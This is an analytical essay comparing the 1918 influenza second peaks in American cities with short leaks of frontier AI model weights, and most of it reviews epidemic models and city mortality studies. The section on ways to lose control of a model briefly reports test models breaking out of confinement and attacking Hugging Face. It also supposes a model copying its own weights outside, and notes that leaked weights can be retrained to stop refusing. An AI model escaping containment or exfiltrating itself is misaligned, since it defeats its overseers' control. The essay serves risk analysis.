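# Do short lapses in containment decide the outcome? The 1918 influenza record and leaks of frontier AI model weights

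## The question and the argument to be tested

A lapse in containment is a period in which a protective measure is off or fails, whether or not anyone restores it later. In the autumn of 1918, American cities closed schools and banned gatherings to slow an influenza pandemic. Several lifted the measures after a few weeks, and deaths there then rose again. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, also try to contain something, since each model exists as a file that they want to keep under their control. The question is whether the American experience of 1918 is any guide to what would follow if such a file got out for a short time.

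### The 1918 pandemic

A new influenza virus spread around the world in three waves in 1918 and 1919. The spring wave of 1918 was mild, and its first well-documented outbreak was in March at Camp Funston, an army camp in Kansas. The autumn wave caused most of the deaths. A third wave followed in early 1919 and, according to *Spatial dynamics of the 1918 influenza pandemic*, varied more from city to city. The CDC's *1918 Pandemic Influenza Historic Timeline* gives a death toll of 50 million or more worldwide and about 675,000 in the United States, where some 195,000 died in October 1918. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, gives a lower American figure of about 550,000, but that count stops at Easter 1919, before the third wave had ended.

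Doctors had no vaccine and little treatment to offer, so cities relied on non-pharmaceutical interventions, or measures other than drugs and vaccines. Chicago closed theatres, cinemas and night schools and banned public gatherings. San Francisco made anyone serving the public wear a mask, New York required patients to isolate at home or in a city hospital, and officials in Salt Lake City put quarantine signs on the doors of 2,000 homes. Most American cities kept their measures in place for two to eight weeks, according to *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*.

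"Second wave" here means the worldwide wave of autumn 1918. A city had a "second peak" if its deaths fell and then rose again during 1918-19. The argument below is about second peaks.

### How an epidemic grows and stops

The standard way to reason about epidemics goes back to William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick, who in 1927 divided a population into people who are susceptible to an infection, people who currently have it, and people who have recovered and are immune. Ashby and Best (2021), in *Herd immunity*, set out what follows from this. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and no measures apply. It depends on how many people a case meets, how likely each meeting is to pass on the infection, and how long the case stays infectious, so it can differ between two cities with the same virus. The reproduction number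 under actual conditions, R, is

R = R0 × S × (1 − i)

where S is the susceptible share of the population and i is the fraction by which the measures cut transmission. Cases grow while R is above 1 and shrink while it is below 1. Without measures, R reaches 1 when the immune share of the population equals 1 − 1/R0, and this share is the herd immunity threshold.

Suppose an infection with an R0 of 2 reaches a town of 10,000 people, none of them immune. The herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 5,000 people. If the town does nothing, new infections rise until about 5,000 people have caught the disease, then start to fall. But many people are still infectious at that point and go on infecting others, so about 8,000 people have had the disease by the time the epidemic ends. The extra 3,000 are the overshoot.

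Now suppose the town acts early and cuts transmission by 60%. With nearly everyone susceptible, R drops to about 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the outbreak dwindles. The town lifts its measures when 1,000 people have had the disease and a handful are still infectious. R jumps to 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, cases climb again almost as fast as they did at the start, and if the town does nothing more the total ends up near 7,600. All those weeks of closure have spared roughly 400 people. (These totals come from the simplest form of the model, in which everybody mixes at random. Real towns are messier.)

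Fung, Antia and Handel (2012), in *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks*, describe the same mechanism. A measure such as school closure can stop an outbreak, but it makes nobody immune. If a few infected people then arrive and enough of the population is still susceptible, a second outbreak follows. They conclude that when a community can impose control only once, too much control can be as bad as too little, because it leaves so many people susceptible to the next outbreak. On this reasoning, a strict closure achieves its full benefit only if it lasts until something better arrives, such as a vaccine, or if the town can repeat it.

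Falling deaths are therefore also poor evidence of safety while measures are still in force. Ashby and Best recount that after the first COVID-19 waves of 2020, blood tests in most countries found that only about 5-10% of people had been infected. Some people nevertheless attributed the decline in cases to herd immunity, and cases rose again late that year.

The key estimates for 1918 come from *Transmissibility of 1918 pandemic influenza* (2004), in which Mills, Robins and Lipsitch fitted an epidemic model to death records from 45 American cities. The median R was 2 using the first three weeks of each city's epidemic, and 2.7 using the two weeks of fastest growth. To get from R to R0, they needed the share of people still susceptible in September 1918, after the mild spring wave, which nobody had measured. Because ordinary influenza seasons infect 15-25% of people, they took 70% susceptible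 as a cautious lower bound, which gave an R0 of 2.9 or 3.9. An R0 of 2 to 4 implies a herd immunity threshold between 50% and 75%. Most Americans were probably still susceptible when the autumn wave began, though this rests on an inference about the spring wave, not on blood samples.

### Model weights, and four ways to lose control of a model

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. According to RAND, an American research organisation, they encode the model's core capabilities. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Running a finished model costs far less. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) attributes a "proliferation problem" to this gap, because many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

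Most people use a frontier model through a website or through software that sends requests to the developer's servers, and they receive only the answers, not the weights. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, this lets the developer update the safety filters, watch for patterns of misuse, withdraw a customer's access, or switch the whole system off. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. The holder still needs enough computing power to run the model, but can also retrain it briefly on new examples so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Hosting sites can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual users, but it does not stop a determined person if someone has already stored the file or posted it elsewhere.

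People speak loosely of a model "getting out", and the phrase covers four different events.

- A weight leak is an unauthorised copy of the weights leaving the developer's control, whether by theft, insider disclosure or accident. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within a week, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts, they had leaked onto the public internet.
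- An access breach is unauthorised use of a model that still runs on servers under the control of its developer or an authorised host. The intruder has the use of the model without having the file, and the host can cut the intruder off.
- In a planned open release the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. The developer cannot take this back either, but it picks the date and can test the model and build in protections first.
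- A model may also act outside its test environment while its weights stay where they are. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal cyber testing had broken out of their confinement and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. If a model in that position copied its own weights to an outside machine, the event would become a weight leak as well.

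The argument concerns weight leaks, for which there is little direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. (LLaMA does not contradict this finding if it counts as a leak from approved recipients rather than a theft from the developer.) Much of the evidence on how copied weights spread therefore has to come from planned open releases, which resemble leaks only in some ways.

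### What it means for a lapse to dominate

To say that a lapse dominates an outcome is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. The measure used here is the share of total harm that would have been absent had the lapse not occurred:

share = (harm with the lapse − harm without it) / harm with the lapse

A share near 1 means that the lapse accounts for almost everything, and a share near 0 means that the harm was coming anyway.

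If the town could have held its measures until a vaccine arrived, 1,000 people would have caught the disease without the lapse, compared with 7,600 with it. The lapse's share of the cases is then 6,600/7,600, or about 87%. If there was no vaccine and the town would have had to reopen a month later anyway, the second outbreak would have come a month later and infected about as many people, so the share is close to zero. The town's decision and the number of people who fell ill are the same in both cases, and the share differs only because of what would have happened at the end of the closure.

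A leak raises the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and they warn that it is hard to estimate. A leaked frontier model also has to be compared with the open-weight models that will catch up with it. In February 2026, they estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. This gap is the lead time, and harm that people would have done anyway with the later open model does not count towards the leak. A low share of harm from one leak would not show that repeated leaks are acceptable, because, as Bengio and colleagues caution, a series of releases that each add a small and seemingly acceptable risk can add up to a large one.

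The argument that short lapses decide the outcome depends on two claims. The first is that it matters greatly whether a lapse occurs at all, and the second is that its length matters little once it has begun. The influenza evidence does not support them equally. Mills and colleagues put the doubling time of infections in 1918 at about three days. At that pace, infections in a city that dropped its measures would have doubled in three days and grown about 25-fold in two weeks. So with influenza the length of a lapse matters a great deal, at least until the virus starts to run out of susceptible people. An access breach is similar, since an intruder can do more in a month than in an hour. If length matters little for a weight leak, the reason must be some property of files that influenza does not share.

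### The argument in five premises

Researchers have applied epidemic models to other problems in AI. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models harmful behaviour that spreads between cooperating AI agents through the text they exchange, not through model weights. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies R0 and herd immunity to AI-generated text that contaminates the training data of later models. Its R0 of 2.62 comes from a scenario, not a measurement. No author appears to have compared the American relaxations of 1918 with a leak of model weights, so the argument below combines separate literatures on epidemics and on AI.

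1. Cities that relaxed their measures early lost much of what they had gained.
2. This happened because most people were still susceptible, so a little remaining infection was enough to start the epidemic again.
3. People who obtain leaked weights can copy them onward, and nobody can recall the copies.
4. So a short leak ends in the same spread as a long one.
5. Spread determines harm.

If all five hold, a brief leak does nearly all the damage that a long one would do, and it dominates the outcome.

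Premise 1 relies on Bootsma and Ferguson's study of American cities, *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). It found that the measures reduced total deaths only moderately, perhaps by 10-30%, and often had little effect because cities introduced them too late and lifted them too early. "What happened when American cities lifted their controls" checks the premise against the record of individual cities. "Why early relaxation cost so much: the timing results of Bootsma and Ferguson" examines premise 2 against the rival explanations that the virus changed or that people changed their behaviour voluntarily.

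The step from premise 3 to premise 4 looks like the weakest. A file that nobody can recall may still be on only three computers. Wide spread also requires an equivalent of the susceptible population, presumably people who want the file, can find it and have the hardware to run it. For the argument to hold, copies must reach these people whether the leak lasted an hour or a month. "What past leaks and breaches of AI models show" and "What can still be done once copies are out" deal with premise 3. "A pause in control and a breach of quarantine" and "How copied weights spread, and where infection is a poor model" test premise 4, and "How much harm an early leak adds" tests premise 5.

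## What happened when American cities lifted their controls

Premise 1 is that cities which relaxed their measures early lost much of what they had gained. There is good evidence that deaths rose again in many cities after they reopened, but the premise also requires that the rise was large enough to cancel much of the benefit of closing. It is harder to say how much of the benefit each city lost, and the amount varies a good deal.

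### The surveys of 1918 cities

The fullest survey is by Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*. They searched newspapers, health department reports and census returns for 43 cities, home to about 22% of Americans, and followed each city for 24 weeks, from 8 September 1918 to 22 February 1919. They measured the excess death rate, which is the number of deaths from pneumonia and influenza per 100,000 people above the usual number for the time of year. The cities had 115,340 excess deaths over that period, or 500 per 100,000 people.

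They sorted the measures into school closures, bans on public gatherings, and isolation of the sick together with quarantine of their contacts. They counted each day that a legal order affecting a large part of the population was in force, but did not count voluntary advice. They then added up the days for all three kinds of measure, so a city that closed its schools and banned gatherings for the same 30 days scored 60. The most common combination was a school closure with a gathering ban, which 34 cities used for a median of four weeks. This coding does not account for how many people obeyed an order, and it treats a closure with many exemptions the same as a thorough one.

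Cities with more days of control measures tended to have fewer deaths, but the link was loose. The rank correlation was -0.39, where -1 would mean that cities with more days of measures always had fewer deaths, and 0 would mean no relation. The 21 cities with the most days had a median of 451 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 559 for the 21 with the fewest. One striking exception was Grand Rapids, Michigan, which took no measures until 17 days after its deaths began to accelerate but had the lowest death rate of all 43 cities.

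The finding about second peaks matters more for premise 1. Markel and colleagues name 18 cities where deaths peaked twice, most of them in the Midwest and West. None of the 43 cities had a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force. They argue that each city with two peaks served as its own control, since deaths fell after the city imposed its measures and typically rose after it dropped them.

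In 1918 a second peak hardly ever came before a city reopened. This is good evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds, because officials usually lifted the measures within weeks, once deaths had fallen, so a second peak seldom had time to begin while the first measures were in force. Many cities also reopened without a second peak, including Philadelphia and Boston, where the first peaks had been very severe.

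Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch studied 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities, also in 2007. Cities that acted early had peak weekly death rates about 50% lower than cities that acted late or not at all, according to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007). Scientific American reported that their total deaths were only about 20% lower. One would expect this gap if early action delayed more deaths than it prevented. Hatchett's team also found that cities which had kept illness and deaths low at the start ran a greater risk of a large second wave once they lifted their controls. Lipsitch told CIDRAP News that slowing transmission is "just delay," except that it buys time for a vaccine.

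In the larger sample, second peaks also came mostly to cities whose first peak had been low. In the 18 cities that Markel and colleagues name as having two peaks, the median first peak was 59 excess deaths per 100,000 in the worst week, compared with 126 in the other 25 cities.

### San Francisco and Denver

San Francisco's first known case was a man who had just returned from Chicago. The health officer, William Hassler, sent him to hospital on 23 September and quarantined his home. By 9 October the city had at least 169 cases, and a week later it had more than 2,000. The Influenza Encyclopedia's *San Francisco*, part of a University of Michigan history of the epidemic in 50 cities, describes a meeting on 17 October between the mayor, health officials and the owners of theatres and dance halls. The owners supported a closure because fear of the disease was already keeping customers away.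 One owner had lost about 40% of his takings. The next day the city closed its schools and places of amusement and banned social gatherings, but let churches stay open. From 25 October everyone had to wear a mask in public. Police arrested 110 people on 27 October alone for not wearing one properly.

By the end of October there had been nearly 20,000 cases and more than 1,000 deaths in the city, but new cases were falling. Most theatres reopened on 16 November to full houses. At noon on 21 November a whistle sounded across the city and people threw their masks into the street. The schools reopened four days later.

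On 7 December the mayor announced that influenza was epidemic again and asked people to put their masks back on. Hassler believed that the city had stamped the disease out and that infected visitors were bringing it back. If so, the new cases were introductions rather than a revival of the old outbreak. Officials did not consider a second closure and relied on masks alone, many of which were thin gauze or chiffon. After a day in January with more than 600 new cases, they made masks compulsory again from the 17th. Over 2,000 people came to a meeting of the new Anti-Mask League to object, and the mayor withdrew the order on 1 February. More than 3,000 residents died over the autumn and winter. Most of them must have died after October, although some of those deaths came in the two weeks before the theatres reopened.

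On 5 October, Denver ordered its churches, schools and cinemas to close, according to Denver Health's *1918 Pandemic Flu versus Novel Coronavirus* (2020). It later banned outdoor meetings, public funerals and social gatherings in private homes. City officials hoped to reopen the theatres on 26 October, but the state board of health refused on 25 October because cases had not fallen as hoped. City and state officials agreed on a reopening plan on 7 November, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia.

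William Sharpley, Denver's chief health official, lifted the ban on 11 November. The First World War ended the same day, and thousands of people crowded into the streets, hotels and theatres. On 21 November Sharpley predicted that the death rate would be back to normal in another week. Eighteen influenza patients died the next day, according to the Denver Public Library, and the city closed again and required shoppers to wear masks. Business owners protested so fiercely that the mayor let them reopen, according to the local television station Denver7. Most people ignored the mask order, and the city had withdrawn it by 30 November, according to the Molly Brown House Museum's *Spanish flu of 1918*. The epidemic hardly eased in December.

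A rough calculation shows how much of Denver's loss came late. The city had counted about 500 influenza deaths by the middle of November. Markel and colleagues put its excess death rate for the 24 weeks at 631 per 100,000, which in a city of almost 250,000 people is close to 1,600 deaths. About two thirds of the deaths therefore seem to have come after the reopening. (The city's count and the excess count use different methods, so the fraction is only approximate.)

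The reopening did not necessarily cause all of these deaths. Markel and colleagues estimate that people who died of influenza in 1918 had caught it about ten days earlier. Most of those who died in Denver on 22 November had therefore caught it around the day the ban ended, too soon for a new epidemic to have grown in the reopened theatres. Infection was probably still common when Sharpley lifted the ban. And since the city reopened on Armistice Day, nobody can separate the effects of the reopening from those of the celebrations.

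Officials in San Francisco and Denver thought the epidemic was over and meant to reopen permanently. San Francisco made masks compulsory again 57 days after lifting the requirement, and it never closed its theatres again. Denver had only 11 days between its two closures, but at the doubling time of three days estimated for 1918, infections can grow about 13-fold in that time, and the second closure then collapsed. Neither history shows what happens when a city reopens for a day or two, closes again and stays closed. Fourteen of the 43 cities closed their schools twice and Kansas City closed its schools three times, but Markel and colleagues did not analyse whether a longer gap between closures led to more deaths. The record is therefore informative about lifting controls too soon, but it provides very little evidence about short interruptions that are quickly repaired.

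### How much of the gain was lost

The figures below, all from Markel and colleagues, compare the two cities with St Louis, often cited as the success of 1918, and Philadelphia, often cited as the failure. Death rates are per 100,000 people, and the delay runs from the day deaths passed twice their usual level.

| City | Delay before first measure | Total days of measures | Excess deaths in worst week of first peak | Two peaks? | Excess deaths over 24 weeks |
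|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis | 1 day | 143 | 30 | Yes | 358 |
| Denver | 9 days | 151 | 55 | Yes | 631 |
| San Francisco | 11 days | 67 | 143 | Yes | 673 |
| Philadelphia | 8 days | 51 | 250 | No | 748 |

Denver is the best evidence for premise 1. Its first peak was less than a quarter as high as Philadelphia's, yet its final death rate was only about 16% lower. Denver had lost most of its October gain by February. San Francisco fits less well because it acted late and its first peak was already high, so it had a smaller gain to lose.

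St Louis also had a second peak, but its death rate was less than half of Philadelphia's. Its school closure and gathering ban each lasted about ten weeks. Denver had measures in place for slightly more days in total than St Louis but had 76% more deaths, so the number of days cannot be the whole explanation.

St Louis was one of several cities that had two peaks and a low death rate. After Grand Rapids, the seven cities with the lowest death rates in the survey were all on the two-peak list: Minneapolis, Indianapolis, Milwaukee, Toledo, Columbus, St Louis and Rochester. The 18 cities on the list averaged 443 excess deaths per 100,000, and the other 25 averaged 551. The list may be incomplete. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, also sees a second peak in New Orleans, which had one of the highest death rates.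 Adding New Orleans to the list changes the averages to 458 and 543, so the cities with two peaks still have the lower average.

The seven western cities, however, averaged 529 excess deaths per 100,000, only slightly fewer than the 555 in the eastern cities, even though six of the seven kept measures in place for 127 to 168 days. Six of the seven also had second peaks. The average in the Midwest and South was 413. Second peaks seem to have erased most of the western cities' advantage over the East, while the midwestern cities kept much of theirs, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

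Premise 1 therefore holds for Denver and perhaps for the West as a whole, but it is too strong for American cities in general. A typical city with two peaks lost part of the benefit of its controls but still did better than a typical city with one peak. It might have done better still by keeping its controls longer. Bootsma and Ferguson built a model to estimate this effect, which can't be observed directly because the cities didn't keep their controls longer.

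### Did the measures save lives at all?

Some economists doubt that the controls reduced deaths by much. If they are right, cities had little to lose by lifting them. Officials imposed controls as cases rose and lifted them after the peak, so deaths influenced the controls as well as the reverse. A simple correlation between the two cannot separate these effects.

Barro tried to get round this by using each city's distance from Boston, where the autumn wave first took hold. Cities farther away had more warning and kept their measures for longer, and distance should not have affected deaths in any other way. (He also used whether a city had a powerful mayor, which made little difference.) Across 45 cities, longer measures clearly lowered the peak relative to the average week. Their effect on total deaths was small and not statistically significant. About 47 extra days of measures went with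 roughly 40 fewer deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of 520.

The estimate for those 47 days is not statistically significant, but that does not show the measures had no effect, since the margin of error runs from about 23% fewer deaths to about 6% more. Barro also warns that the method may be unreliable for total deaths, because distance and mayors become weak predictors of the measures once the analysis accounts for other variables. He suggests that either the measures were too short, as school closures and gathering bans averaged only 36 days each, or such measures mostly delay deaths. Australia's experience points towards the explanation that the measures were too short. The country kept the virus out through 1918 with a strict maritime quarantine, and influenza eventually killed 0.3% of its people, against an average of 1.4% across 48 countries.

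Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found that combining fast and strict measures lowered peak mortality by 50% and total excess deaths by 24-34%, a more favourable result than Barro's. Part of the disagreement arises because Barro's main estimate uses the length of the measures, and a long closure that begins after most people have caught the disease cannot save many of them. Most of the 24-34% range lies just outside Barro's margin of error, but the fast and strict cities also differed from the rest by more than 47 days' worth of measures, so the two results are closer than they look. Both studies find flatter peaks, and most of this work is compatible with a moderate reduction in total deaths, of perhaps a fifth.

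These economists added a few cities to the sample, but they took most of their records of the measures from Markel and colleagues, so a mistake in those records could affect all of their results. John Barry, who wrote the history *The Great Influenza*, argued in 2007 that the New York record was wrong. By Barro's summary, the city announced a quarantine but probably never carried it out seriously, in which case its 73 days of measures should be zero. Barry also objected to the treatment of Chicago.

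Markel's team answered criticism of its treatment of New York and Chicago in the CDC's *A Commentary on the JAMA Study's Interpretation of the Influenza Experiences*. The team pointed out that New York's Board of Health made influenza a reportable disease on 17 September 1918, which obliged doctors to isolate patients under the city's sanitary code. Newspapers of the time described the isolation of actual cases. The team conceded that nobody can measure exactly how far people complied in New York or any of the other cities. For Chicago, the team repeated the analysis with the gathering ban starting on 17 October instead of 26 September. This reduced the city's total from 68 days of measures to 47 and weakened the correlation between duration and deaths across all 43 cities from -0.39 to -0.35.

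They published no such recalculation for New York. Barro recalculated his own estimates with New York's measures set to zero, and the results barely changed. The dispute has little bearing on premise 1, because New York never closed its schools or banned gatherings and so had no closure to lift. But it does show a weakness in all of these studies, which measure orders rather than behaviour.

Chapelle (2021) raises a more radical challenge in *The medium-term impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, which follows the same 43 cities until 1924. He compared how death rates changed after 1917 in cities with more and fewer days of measures, which removes any fixed differences between the cities. Cities with longer measures did better in October 1918 and worse in November and December. From 1918 to 1924, 46 extra days of measures were associated with about 7% more deaths from all causes, or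 about 3% more after he allowed for differences between regions. He suggests that people who escaped the 1918 virus also missed the immunity it would have given them against its descendants.

The reversal in November and December fits the history of second peaks. The higher mortality in later years is harder to accept as an effect of the measures. By Chapelle's estimates without regional controls, 46 extra days of measures would have added about 64 deaths per 100,000 people each year, or about 450 over seven years. That is nearly as many as the epidemic of 1918-19 caused in these cities. A lack of immunity to influenza seems too small a cause for so large an effect, and when he looked only at deaths from influenza and pneumonia, most of his estimates were not statistically significant. Cities with long measures were also concentrated in the West, where populations were younger and growing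 faster. He tested for migration, age, air pollution and several other differences, and the effect shrank in some tests but did not disappear. If he is right, the measures did even less good in the long run than the 24-week figures suggest, and keeping them longer would not have helped without a vaccine.

### Other explanations for the second peaks

The argument being tested is that second peaks occurred because many people had not yet caught the disease. But several other things changed in the same weeks.

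Bootsma and Ferguson's *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* suggests that people reduced their contacts when deaths were high, without being ordered to. San Francisco's theatres were losing customers before the city closed them. When deaths fell, people presumably began to meet again, and some would have done so even under a ban. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that this weakens the case for the measures, because people did not necessarily do what officials recommended. Hatchett replied that the outcome matters more than the exact cause, since communities that took action did reduce transmission.

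Hatchett's answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to act early, but less so for one deciding when to stop, because an order that people no longer obey may achieve little, as Denver found with its masks. An explanation based on private behaviour is also compatible with one based on susceptibility, since people who resume their social lives can restart an epidemic only if enough of them can still catch the disease.

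The season might also explain the second peaks, which came as winter set in. But Minneapolis and St Paul are neighbours with the same weather, and only Minneapolis is on the list of cities with two peaks. Minneapolis imposed its first measures on 12 October, while St Paul waited until 6 November. Cold weather may have made second peaks larger, but it cannot explain why Minneapolis had one and St Paul apparently did not. Barro was surprised to find that colder cities had lower excess death rates over the whole period.

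Immunity might have worn off between October and December, or the virus might have changed enough to infect people a second time. Either would have put people who had already been ill at risk again, so cities with severe first peaks should have had second peaks too, but they generally did not. Philadelphia had the highest first peak of all 43 cities and is not on the list, while most of the cities on it had low first peaks, with San Francisco the main exception. This pattern favours the susceptibility explanation over both alternatives, though it does not rule out a small contribution from either.

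There is little direct evidence about the virus. Markel and colleagues knew of one genetic variant from the autumn wave and saw no sign that it differed in severity. Humphreys noted in 2018 that all the reconstructed genomes came from after the autumn wave began, so nobody could tell what had changed since the spring.

One result seems to conflict with this. Markel and colleagues found no correlation between the 43 cities' death rates in successive waves of the pandemic, so a city with a mild autumn wave was no more likely than any other to have a severe winter wave. Hatchett's team, by contrast, found that a mild first wave raised the risk of a severe second wave after cities relaxed their controls. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* attributes this partly to strong first waves leaving fewer susceptible people.

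Much of the conflict probably comes from how the waves were dated. Markel and colleagues defined the autumn wave as September to December 1918 and the winter wave as January to April 1919. Deaths in Denver rose again in late November, so its October peak and much of its second rise both count as autumn deaths. San Francisco's second rise began in December and continued in January, so it is split between the two waves. When a low first peak and a high second peak are counted in the same total, comparing that total with the winter wave cannot show whether the first peak led to the second. Chapelle's monthly figures avoid this problem, and they show that cities with longer measures fared better than the others in October but worse in November.

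Barro also found no correlation between cities' influenza deaths from January to April 1918 and their deaths that autumn. This could mean that a spring infection gave little protection. But the spring wave was so mild that deaths are a poor guide to how many people it infected, so the result does not settle whether infection protected them.

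## Why early relaxation cost so much: the timing results of Bootsma and Ferguson

According to Premise 2, the second peaks occurred because most people could still catch the disease when their city reopened, so a little remaining infection was enough to restart the epidemic. Martin Bootsma of Utrecht University and Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London examined this by modelling the epidemic in individual cities and changing the dates of the measures. Their results support the premise. But the arithmetic of epidemics also limits how much any temporary measure could have saved, which affects how much of the loss we can blame on reopening early.

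### What Bootsma and Ferguson did

In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson asked whether public health measures could explain both the shapes of the epidemics and the numbers of deaths in American cities. These cities were suitable to study because they had put more effort into such measures than Europe had, and because some had one peak in deaths while others had two.

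Bootsma and Ferguson first found that cities with a high death rate in 1917, before the pandemic, tended to have more excess deaths in 1918. Some cities may simply have been less healthy, perhaps for social or demographic reasons. For the 23 cities where they had at least some dates for the measures, they found a stronger correlation between acting early in the city's own epidemic and having fewer deaths.

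A correlation cannot show what would have happened if a city had reopened later. Bootsma and Ferguson therefore fitted an epidemic model to the weekly deaths in the 16 cities with nearly complete dates. In such a model, transmission drops when the measures begin and rises again when they end. The modellers adjust the quantities they don't know, such as how far the measures cut transmission, until the model's deaths match the recorded deaths. They can then change the dates and rerun the model.

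The model also had to allow for voluntary caution when deaths were high. In outline, such a model has

transmission rate = normal rate × (1 − cut from official measures) × caution factor

where the caution factor is 1 when there have been no recent deaths and falls as deaths mount. When deaths drop, people relax and the factor climbs back towards 1, even if officials change nothing. Private caution can therefore produce a second wave by itself. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* concludes that it plausibly explains the several waves in Sydney in 1919, and that people there need only have halved their contacts at most. The reproduction numbers in Sydney's waves were very similar, which is further evidence against the idea that the virus came back because it had become more infectious.

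The fitted model reproduced the American epidemics well. San Francisco, St Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City had the most effective measures, which cut transmission by up to 30-50%. Yet the estimated reduction in total deaths was only about 10-30%. According to CIDRAP News, this was because the measures had blocked transmission so well that many residents were still vulnerable when the measures ended. Ferguson said in Scientific American's *Quick Action Slowed Spread of 1918 Flu* that "largely they were just delaying the inevitable." All four cities had a second peak.

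San Francisco would have had 25% more deaths without its control measures, according to Medical Xpress' *Rapid response was crucial to containing the 1918 flu pandemic* (2007), which reprints a statement by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. By that estimate, the measures prevented 25 of every 125 deaths, or 20%. If the city had kept its controls in place continuously from September 1918 through May 1919, it might have reduced deaths by more than 90%.

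The 90% figure is for controls that ran from September, but San Francisco did not close its theatres and schools until 18 October. Those controls would have started earlier as well as finished later, so some of the gap between 20% and 90% would have come from the earlier start, and not only from staying closed in November.

### How far to trust the model

*Effects of reactive social distancing on the 1918 influenza pandemic* points out that Bootsma and Ferguson needed separate parameters for each city, whereas its own model used one common set for 334 administrative units in England and Wales. A good fit is weaker evidence when the modellers can adjust more numbers for each city. Some of what Bootsma and Ferguson attributed to a city's measures may have been due to other differences between cities.

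In *A Model of Economic Activity in San Francisco During the 1918 Influenza*, Velde (2022) estimates that the city's intervention reduced deaths by only a few percent, compared with the 20% implied by Bootsma and Ferguson's result. Velde used daily deaths and daily ridership on public transport, a rough record of how much people went out. People in the model decide how active to be based on recent infections or deaths, and official measures restrict them further.

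Both estimates rest on a model, and they can't both be right. Velde's has the advantage of a direct measure of behaviour, though for only one city. If Velde's estimate is closer to the truth, the orders in San Francisco achieved little, and lifting them cannot have caused many deaths. For San Francisco, that would weaken premise 1 more than premise 2, which can hold whether people had stayed in because of an order or because of fear.

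### Why deaths fell by less than transmission

Kermack and McKendrick's division of a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people is known as the SIR model. As Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, set it out, it has three equations:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

d(recovered)/dt = γI

S and I are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infectious. New infections occur at the rate βSI, because each one requires contact between an infectious person and a susceptible one, and infectious people recover at the rate γ. Infections grow as long as βS is greater than γ. Since R0 equals β/γ, this is the same as S being greater than 1/R0, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/R0.

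The equations also give the share of people who have caught the disease by the end. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and shows that S shrinks exponentially as the recovered share grows: S = exp(−R0 × recovered share). When the epidemic is over, nobody is infectious. If a share z has recovered, then 1 − z is still susceptible, and so

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

This is the final-size relation, which assumes that nobody was immune at the start. Solving it takes trial and error. For an R0 of 2, putting 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 1 − exp(−1.6), or 0.798, so the final size is very close to 80%.

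The herd immunity threshold for the same R0 is 50%. If a city controls the disease for a while and then returns to normal life without a vaccine, the best outcome is to end its measures with exactly 50% of people immune and almost nobody infectious. This removes the overshoot, so 50% of people catch the disease instead of 80%, or about 37% fewer infections. Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, confirm by simulation that this is the optimum when everybody mixes alike.

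The ceiling depends on R0. The review *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* cites an estimate by Ferguson and others that R0 was about 2 in 1918, with a range of 1.4 to 2.8, so the values below cover most of the plausible range.

| R0 | Infected with no measures | Herd immunity threshold | Most that a temporary measure can avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 37% |
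| 3 | 94% | 67% | 29% |

Immunity left over from the spring wave does not change the last column if we use the R at the start of the autumn wave instead of R0. With the higher estimate by Mills and colleagues, an R of 2.7, the ceiling is 31%.

By these figures, a temporary measure could not have saved much more than a third, so Bootsma and Ferguson's 10-30% does not by itself mean that the measures were feeble. A city that saved 30% achieved most of what was possible at an R0 of 2, and about all of it at an R0 of 3. San Francisco's 20% was a little over half of the maximum at an R0 of 2, so without a vaccine, better timing could have saved at most another 17 percentage points there.

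These ceilings are for infections, and they apply to deaths only if the same proportion of patients die. A lower peak might have improved each patient's odds of survival by reducing the load on hospitals, and Ferguson thought that slowing the spread could prevent some extra deaths this way. The ceilings also assume that everybody mixes at random. In a real city, the people with the most contacts tend to catch the disease first. Di Lauro and colleagues note that the population may therefore reach herd immunity earlier than the simple formula implies.

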